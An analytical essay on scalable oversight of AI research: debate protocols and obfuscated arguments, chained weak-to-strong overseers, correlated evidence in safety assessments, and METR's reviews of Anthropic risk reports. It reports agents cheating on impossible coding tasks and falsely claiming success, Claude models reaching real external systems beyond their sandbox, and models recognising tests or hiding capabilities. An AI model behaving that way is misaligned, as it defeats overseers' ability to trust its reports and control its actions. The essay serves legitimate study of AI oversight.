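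Adding links makes each game easier for the overseer but creates more chances to fail. Suppose that skill at the game rises by one point for every point of general ability, for overseers and opponents alike. Let D be the total gap, n the number of links, and a the overseer's head start, meaning how many points it would lead by against an opponent of equal general ability. The formula for the whole chain is then

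P = (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))^(−n)

For a gap of 400 points, it gives these chances of success:

| Overseer's head start | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Without a head start, a longer chain is worse. With a head start of 400 points, two links are better than one across a 400-point gap. Each of the two overseers wins 76% of the time, so both win about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single link. The odds still fall as the gap widens. Every further 400 points requires two more links and multiplies the chance of success by about 0.58, so the best possible chain succeeds 33% of the time across 800 points and 19% across 1,200.

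Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the ratings from their games, choosing the best number of links for each. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the coding game and 9.4% for the role-play. The debate figure, the highest of the four, is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

These figures are rough projections. The 14 models that Engels and colleagues tested in early 2025 spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so no game involved a gap of 400. In the coding game, even the strongest models did not clearly beat the weakest overseers more than half the time. The 10% estimate comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. Stronger models scored higher because more of their hidden flaws worked, and their working flaws were no harder to detect. That advantage must stop growing once nearly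 all of a model's flaws work, so the estimate may be too pessimistic for this kind of code. But real sabotage could be much subtler than these flaws, which were often obvious to people.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes too much about what happens after an overseer wins. Catching a hidden flaw in a program does not make the system that wrote it trustworthy. The overseer would also have to train the stronger system successfully, and the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on a production model produced no clear gain. A laboratory would then have to repeat the process for every new generation of models. If each generation had a 10% chance of an uncaught failure, the chance of avoiding any such failure would fall below half by the seventh generation.

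### What debate theory offers a limited judge

Engels and colleagues measured how well particular judges did. Theorists have instead tried to design debate rules that lead a judge of fixed ability to the right answer, however capable the debaters are.

The original theory, which Irving and colleagues published in 2018, relies on narrowing a dispute until it is small enough to check. Suppose one AI reports the result of a million-step calculation, and another says the result is wrong. The first AI states what the computer's memory held halfway through, and the second says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the disputed half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With perfect play, this kind of debate lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory,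 even if solving them takes impossibly long.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much a judge has to read when one debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation and the other points to one that is wrong. For m operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million operations and 24 for two million. If alignment research worked this way, an agent could double the size of an analysis and add almost nothing to the reviewer's work, though the reviewer's total work would still grow with the number of separate claims in dispute.

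The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether the judge's task would stay so small with realistic debaters. The result also concerns questions with exact answers, where the judge can check an operation against a rule. Deciding whether a transcript shows deception may take a lot of judgement, unlike reading one bit of a calculation, which takes none.

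### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described what can happen when debaters have limited computing power. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 has factors, so at least one of those claims must be false, but saying which one would require knowing where the factors are. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, nearly every small claim the judge checks will be true.

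In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the mistake. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the number-theory example would matter much in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. Their experiments with human debaters worried them more. For every physics question they studied, they believed a dishonest debater could build an argument the judge could not distinguish from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. One about icebergs had more than 20 steps before the debaters had fully worked out a second branch, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

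Alignment research seems vulnerable to this. An agent might argue from 400 experiments that a new model is not scheming, while a critic has good reason to think the model is scheming but can't say which experiment went wrong. The critic can only tell the reviewer that there is probably a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether the argument was sound by reading a few of the experiments.

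One response is to make the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives rules for doing this under which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, however, that the written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

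### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a different solution, which does not require the honest side to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into parts, and an estimator assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and marks its estimate as too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until a person can judge what remains. The prover earns points by identifying errors in the estimates.

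Suppose the prover makes a false claim and divides it into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator determines that one part is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true, so it rejects the main claim while expressing only slight doubt about each part. If the prover picks a part and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when the part is false, so its average gain is zero. The prover can profit only if it has more information than the estimator about where the flaw is.

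A prover with a true claim must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because a one-in-ten chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be false. If the conclusion that a drug works depends on a majority of studies, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

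The prover must also be able to answer each part of its own argument correctly, and the two AIs must have similar abilities. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator has no defence against. The rules can therefore help a weak judge supervise two strong AIs, but they do not enable a weak AI to debate a strong one successfully.

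The proof also leaves practical obstacles. The bound on how much computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. With ten parts, that factor alone is about a billion. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, which nobody would have. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training found something similar.

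An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers, who are now among the authors, found and corrected it, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The error shows that people can miss mistakes in formal arguments about oversight.

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it solved the original examples. A judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that looked the same, and the new rules still reject those that are unstable. Barnes noted that the rules therefore exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. In alignment research, Lean could check some of those proofs, but an assessment that a model is safe may also depend on several things all being true, and if one is false,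 more evidence for the others won't help. The monitor must have worked, the model must not have recognised the tests, and the tests must have covered the dangerous behaviour.

### How much a reviewer would have to check

The latest theoretical result, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), replaces the estimates with random checks. In the proposed protocol, one AI divides its claim into parts and says which are true. If its opponent objects that the argument is too fragile, the first AI loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, favoring those that matter most, and the debate continues on that part. A person judges the last part.

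Suppose an AI says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and that a majority would be enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the AI listed as supporting it don't, so checking one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. Suppose instead the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. The opponent can have that argument thrown out, because a single bad paper would overturn the majority and a reviewer might have to check all 50 to find it.

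The new rules improve on prover-estimator debate by working for each question, not just on average, and by making honesty the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The opponent also only needs to understand the structure of the argument well enough to see which parts matter, without knowing which parts are false.

The drawback is the number of checks. If an argument has d levels, one run catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is one in 64, so a reviewer would need about 190 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. At five minutes per judgement, this takes 16 hours. With five levels, it takes about 3,100 runs and more than 250 hours. Checking every claim would take far longer, since an argument with 99 parts at each of three levels has nearly a million final claims. But 250 hours for one conclusion is still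 too much for a team with a backlog. If the debaters could find every error, a judge would need only 23 bits.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only way to learn about human judgement is to ask people for verdicts. Better debating rules alone will therefore not overcome this limit. A laboratory could train an AI to imitate the reviewers and give most of the verdicts, but then it would have to trust the imitation.

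### Weaker judges in recent experiments

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. Their models had one to eight billion parameters and debated questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator's guesses were all close to 50%.

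Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. Their results don't establish this, because the models may have been too weak to debate. The debates were also short, and none tested obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the theory doesn't come with a working training method, but it gives little evidence about whether stronger models could learn to debate.

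Debates without special training have had more success, but only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that on code and logic problems, a critic helped a weaker AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two model pairings where debate did not help, the judge checked far less once a critic was added. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so a laboratory could get most of the benefit from one critique. It could also test in advance whether a critic is good enough and whether the judge will check its claims, at least on problems with known answers.

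The best oversight format may also change as the gap widens. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judges were on average 6.3 percentage points more accurate with this format than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An answer both advisers agree on is easier for a weak judge to accept, but their agreement offers little protection if both make the same mistake.

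Experiments with AI judges may not predict how well human judges will do. Carro and colleagues kept the debaters the same and varied the judges, and found that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models did not. In a chain of overseers that starts with a person, this is encouraging for the first step but discouraging for all the later ones, where a weaker AI judges a stronger one.

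### What the person at the bottom is judging

Debate theory models human judgement as a function that gives one yes-or-no answer to every question, which leaves out fatigue and disagreement between experts. Suppose a debate about a new model depends on whether it behaved well in 500 tests because it recognised them as tests. Experts who have read the same transcripts could reasonably give different answers. A laboratory could go with the majority, but the verdict would then depend on which experts it asked, even if the debaters were better.

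People may also share a systematic bias. Irving said this could make the whole process unsafe even if the debate worked perfectly. He was particularly worried about automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. Even if both requirements are met, its argument covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous, so it does not cover deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

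Busy reviewers may not use a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in everyday use, a person often just decides whether to accept one model's answer. This resembles the trials with a single adviser and no opponent. In an earlier experiment with human advisers, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

A reviewer who settles a randomly chosen part of a stable argument between evenly matched debaters is still judging the research in a limited sense. The reviewer's verdict can overturn the conclusion, and the laboratory can calculate how likely such checks are to catch a false conclusion. But the reviewer may learn almost nothing else about the research, so hundreds of these verdicts would do little to reduce the catch-up lag.

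In a chain of overseers, the person judges only the first AI system. If the seventh system wrongly approves an experiment by the eighth, the person may never hear about it and might not understand the mistake if they did, so they have to trust the chain. A laboratory could make this trust more reasonable by planting known flaws at every level and measuring how many the overseers catch. But people can plant only the kinds of flaws they can think of, and those are likely to be a shrinking share of the mistakes and deceptions that matter as the capability gap widens.

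## Judging whether a new model is safe from a large body of AI research

Even if reviewers settled every individual dispute correctly, someone would still have to combine the results into an overall safety assessment of the new model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this step could fail without anybody noticing. They are concerned that a laboratory whose results all look good could release a misaligned model because its assessment is wrong. They set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research, and the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since the laboratory would then at least know that it had failed.

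A good assessment has to be calibrated. If a laboratory gives each of a hundred models a 1% chance of being misaligned, about one should turn out misaligned. No laboratory has a hundred such models to test this on, so people have to judge the reasoning behind the estimate instead.

Deciding from a large body of research whether a new model is safe involves two judgements that people tend to make badly. The first is how well a test measures what it stands in for. To predict how a model would act where it could do serious harm, researchers have to rely on its answers to honesty tests, its internal signals and the behaviour of weaker models. The second is how to combine many pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

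### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model can play. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking the model is as likely to be misaligned as safe, then reads ten papers. Each reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds of safety, so together they raise the odds to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. The chance of misalignment is then about 0.1%.

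Now suppose that after reading everything, the reviewer still sees a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers are worthless. The chance of misalignment becomes

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, a hundred times higher. Each paper could be correct on its own terms, so a reviewer who checked all ten for mistakes might find none.

Writing more papers hardly helps. The table gives the chance of misalignment if each assumption has a separate 20% chance of being false.

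| Number of papers | All independent | All on one assumption | Half on each of two assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10% | 2% |

A laboratory would do better to test the assumption, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, than to have its agents write another ten papers. If a test cut the doubt about the assumption from 20% to 2%, the chance of misalignment would fall to about 1%.

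The answer also depends on what the papers would have found if the assumption were false. Suppose the reviewer's 20% doubt dates from before the results came in, and that a sound study gives a favourable result two times in three if the model is safe and one time in three if it isn't. If a false assumption would turn each study into a coin toss, ten favourable results in a row would be unlikely, so they are evidence for the assumption, and the chance of misalignment is only about 1.5%. But if a false assumption would make every study come out well, as might happen with a model that recognises tests, the same ten results are evidence against the assumption, and the chance of misalignment is about 48%.

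Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings, but others are much harder. Comparing 1,000 papers two at a time would take nearly 500,000 comparisons and could still miss connections that only show up among three or more papers. For example, if someone tosses two coins, the result of each toss and whether the two match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

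A laboratory could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to find, but the laboratory would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Why mistakes in AI research are harder to spot

Human researchers also share assumptions and misjudge evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect these problems to be worse with AI agents, and the calculation above illustrates two of them. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes, and they produce far more papers that someone has to combine.

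Training adds to the problem because it rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can catch 80, and training removes nine-tenths of those 80 but none of the rest. Only 28 errors remain, so the research is better. But reviewers now catch eight of the 28, or 29%, down from 80%. They still miss the same 20 errors, and they have more reason to trust the work.

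Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. This problem is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and a reviewer would have much more trouble finding a leak of that kind.

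The fifth and most speculative reason is that aligning a superintelligent AI may require arguments that no person can follow. The strangest idea in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment was still easy for a specialist to understand. Mathematicians have already accepted AI proofs before understanding them, but they could rely on the proof checker Lean.

There is better evidence that agents misreport their results on hard tasks. According to developer figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The researchers could measure this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as tasks become harder to verify.

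### Why trial and error may not correct the assessment

Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the luminiferous aether to show that a whole field can misjudge the evidence and that further testing often corrects the mistake. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through this invisible medium, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Testing works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to check, and less well in psychology. In alignment research, the decisive test of an overly optimistic assessment is releasing the model, which could be catastrophic.

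The main reply is Carlsmith's comparison of alignment research with other empirical sciences. The comparison fits most alignment research, because researchers can test whether a training method reduces lying in a model too weak to do much harm, find that it doesn't, and try again. It fits the final safety assessment less well, because someone has to extend those findings to a model more capable than any that researchers have studied, and may not get a second try.

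Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that two weeks later the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of such incidents.

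The fourth case took much longer to find. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts did not include the transcripts from this case, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. By then Anthropic had published two risk reports covering Opus 4.6, and METR had reviewed at least part of each.

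Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found nothing else as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years. The conclusion that nothing else was as serious therefore depends on Claude's reading of transcripts that Claude models produced.

The company corrected its assessment through experience, as Carlsmith's comparison would suggest. But it could do so only because the mistakes were survivable, and one of them went undetected for about seven months.

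### Whether reviewers can simply trust the research less

One reader of the Bowkis paper thinks it exaggerates the danger of overconfidence, because people who know that some AI research is bad, but not which parts, will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then influence them only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence.

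Discounting each paper doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions, however. Suppose a reviewer multiplies the odds of safety by 1.2 for each favourable paper, instead of by 2. After ten papers, the reviewer puts the chance of misalignment at about 14%, close to the 10% in the earlier example. After a hundred papers, the same rule gives a chance of about one in 80 million, although the correct answer is still 10%. The reviewer would need to limit the papers' combined weight, which requires some idea of what they have in common.

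A reviewer who did this would be calibrated but couldn't conclude that the model was safe. That is much better than releasing a dangerous model by mistake, but it means the agents' extra research would have done little to make a release possible.

Another reader, who works on verifying AI systems that act in the physical world, thinks people can supervise more of the problem than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure whether their tests have covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved well in them, and they can add any kind of situation they discover they missed. Measurement would then miss much less, mainly cases where a system behaves differently because someone is testing it. This seems right for faults such as sycophancy, which people can already measure. But the cases that measurement would still miss include the scheming model that the assessment is supposed to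 rule out.

A third reader makes a more pessimistic comparison with the 2008 financial crisis. Banks priced mortgage investments with models that accounted for correlation, but they estimated the correlation from years when house prices only rose. Better calculations with the same data would not have helped. Similarly, reviewers of alignment research could map every known connection between papers and still miss one that had not mattered for weaker models.

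### Automation collapse

*Automation collapse*, an earlier piece from the UK institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, argues that if people can't judge the reasoning behind a new alignment method, testing whether the method succeeds still leaves them with much of the same work.

It compares three ways of using AI. In the least automated, people design a method for producing safe AI and have AI systems fill in the details. In a more automated version, AI systems invent the method, and people judge it by running experiments they already understand. In the most automated version, people also check the AI systems' own explanations and newly invented experiments.

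Suppose agents invent a training method, and the laboratory accepts it because the resulting model passes 50 tests. The laboratory needs a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed at least one of them. That reason has to cover the agents, the environment they work in and the tests, including how hard the agents were optimising to pass. The laboratory would have needed the same kind of argument for a method designed by people. The second approach therefore reduces to the first, because people still have to supply the safety argument.

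In Anthropic's experiment on ten known faults, for example, people had to know why the hidden benchmarks and the check for excessive refusal would expose a bad method, but they did not have to understand all 1,601 methods.

*Automation collapse* does not object to such arrangements, which could still make research much faster. It recommends writing the argument before the agents start, then asking whether a simpler arrangement would do. For example, if an agent has to design elaborate experiments to find situations that reveal misbehaviour, researchers may be able to train a separate model just to provoke misbehaviour. People would then have less to analyse, and a weaker and probably safer AI might do the job.

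The laboratory can avoid the collapse by having people check the AI's reasoning directly. A reader of the post points out that the laboratory would then have to explain why an explanation that persuades a person is likely to be true. The trials in which people became more confident in wrong answers show that this would be hard to do.

### Condensing the research and planting errors

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn to make these judgements well. A developer could train them on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing a new one. But people who can't grade the new test can't tell directly whether the skill has carried over. Also, if an existing test is flawed, an agent that learns to predict its results perfectly learns the flaw too.

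The developer could also divide the task into smaller judgements, but some of them would still be difficult. Existing methods, including debate, lack a good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. Safety engineers have proposed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each claim's probability depends on others. A network would give the right answer in the ten-paper example only if someone had thought to include the shared assumption.

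A proposal aimed more directly at reviewers is to condense the research. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of the whole collection. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the other studies, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how good the condensed version was. People would have far less to read, so this might shorten catch-up lag more than any other remedy in the paper.

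The score has two weaknesses, though. A condensed version scores well if it matches the original conclusions, whether or not they are true, so it could score well while reproducing a mistake that runs through the entire collection. An agent might also fill in gaps that a human reader could not. A laboratory could address the second weakness by occasionally giving people the same prediction task.

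Bowkis and colleagues also suggest measuring what reviewers miss. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would look for them with AI help. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%, and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 40, and ten remain. But if reviewers catch real errors only half as often, there were 80, and 50 remain. Training that removes the errors people notice makes the second case more likely, so ten is better treated as a lower limit than as an estimate. The test would still be very useful, because a team that caught only a third of the planted errors should not be trusted to certify a model as safe.

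Researchers could test other parts of the process on questions with known answers. They could ask non-experts to judge work that experts can grade, or give agents the notes from a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data. They could also ask agents to forecast sets of related events, to test directly whether they account for correlation. None of these tests can show how an agent will perform on a question that no expert can answer, but an agent that failed them should not write safety assessments.

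### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders have already tried to judge some real safety assessments. Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In March 2026, METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work. METR used an unredacted copy of the report, other private evidence from Anthropic, and its own measurements of the model.

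METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly doubted whether the alignment tests would have detected a problem, since the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. It was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

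The next review, in May, was harsher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. It lists the private evidence METR received, including an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for faster research. Much of Anthropic's case depended on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later tests supported it and there were no reports of the model automating an important field.

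In both reviews, some of METR's confidence came from what had happened since the model's release. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a new model.

The reviews caught mistakes, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the public reports. The reviews also show how important it is to have a standard to review against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

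Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to what an auditor would need. The 186-page report divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely. But some of the claims could fail together. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, they could hide capabilities in one set of tests and misalignment in another, and both claims would be weaker than they look. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but that review may share any blind spots the models have.

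METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

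For the other part, METR had much more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to help. In August it said, with less confidence than before, that it had not reached the threshold. Better access let METR question a specific claim, but did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

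### How out of date the reviews were

The table gives the dates of the reports and reviews. It also includes METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which agreed with an earlier-format report on older models.

| Anthropic's report | Models covered | METR's review | Time from report to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | METR reviewed drafts |
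| Sabotage report, 11 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Risk report, 24 February 2026, section on automated research | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | May 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Risk report, 14 August 2026, section on misalignment | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
| Risk report, 14 August 2026, section on automated research | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

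The August report described the situation on 15 July, so its information was 97 and 113 days old when METR's two reviews appeared. METR estimates that AI time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, double about every 3.6 months (110 days). If Anthropic's models followed that trend, their time horizons had grown by about 85% by the first review and had doubled by the second. Anthropic had also released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

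A model that misses one report may wait much longer for outside review. According to SiliconANGLE, the reports come out every three to six months. If a model had entered use on 16 July and the next report had described the situation six months later, outside review would have come more than nine months after the model's introduction, given the same publication and review times. By then, time horizons would have grown about sixfold on METR's trend. This delay applies only to outside review, because Anthropic also reviews models before its own staff use them.

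Reading accounts for only part of the delay. METR and Anthropic also had to arrange access, and Anthropic had the right to examine the reviews before publication. Adding reviewers might therefore not have sped up the reviews much, but earlier access probably would have.

How much a delay matters depends on why the reviewers thought the model was safe. If they understood its motives well, their conclusion might still hold for a somewhat more capable successor trained the same way. METR agreed with Anthropic in October mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that kind of conclusion becomes less reliable as capabilities grow.

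The pilot report partly addressed this. METR notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to also cover future models within a specified scope. A company could define that scope by capability to make clear when the assessment stopped applying. If Anthropic had set the limit at twice the time horizon of its July models, METR's trend suggests that the assessment would have expired around the time the November review came out.
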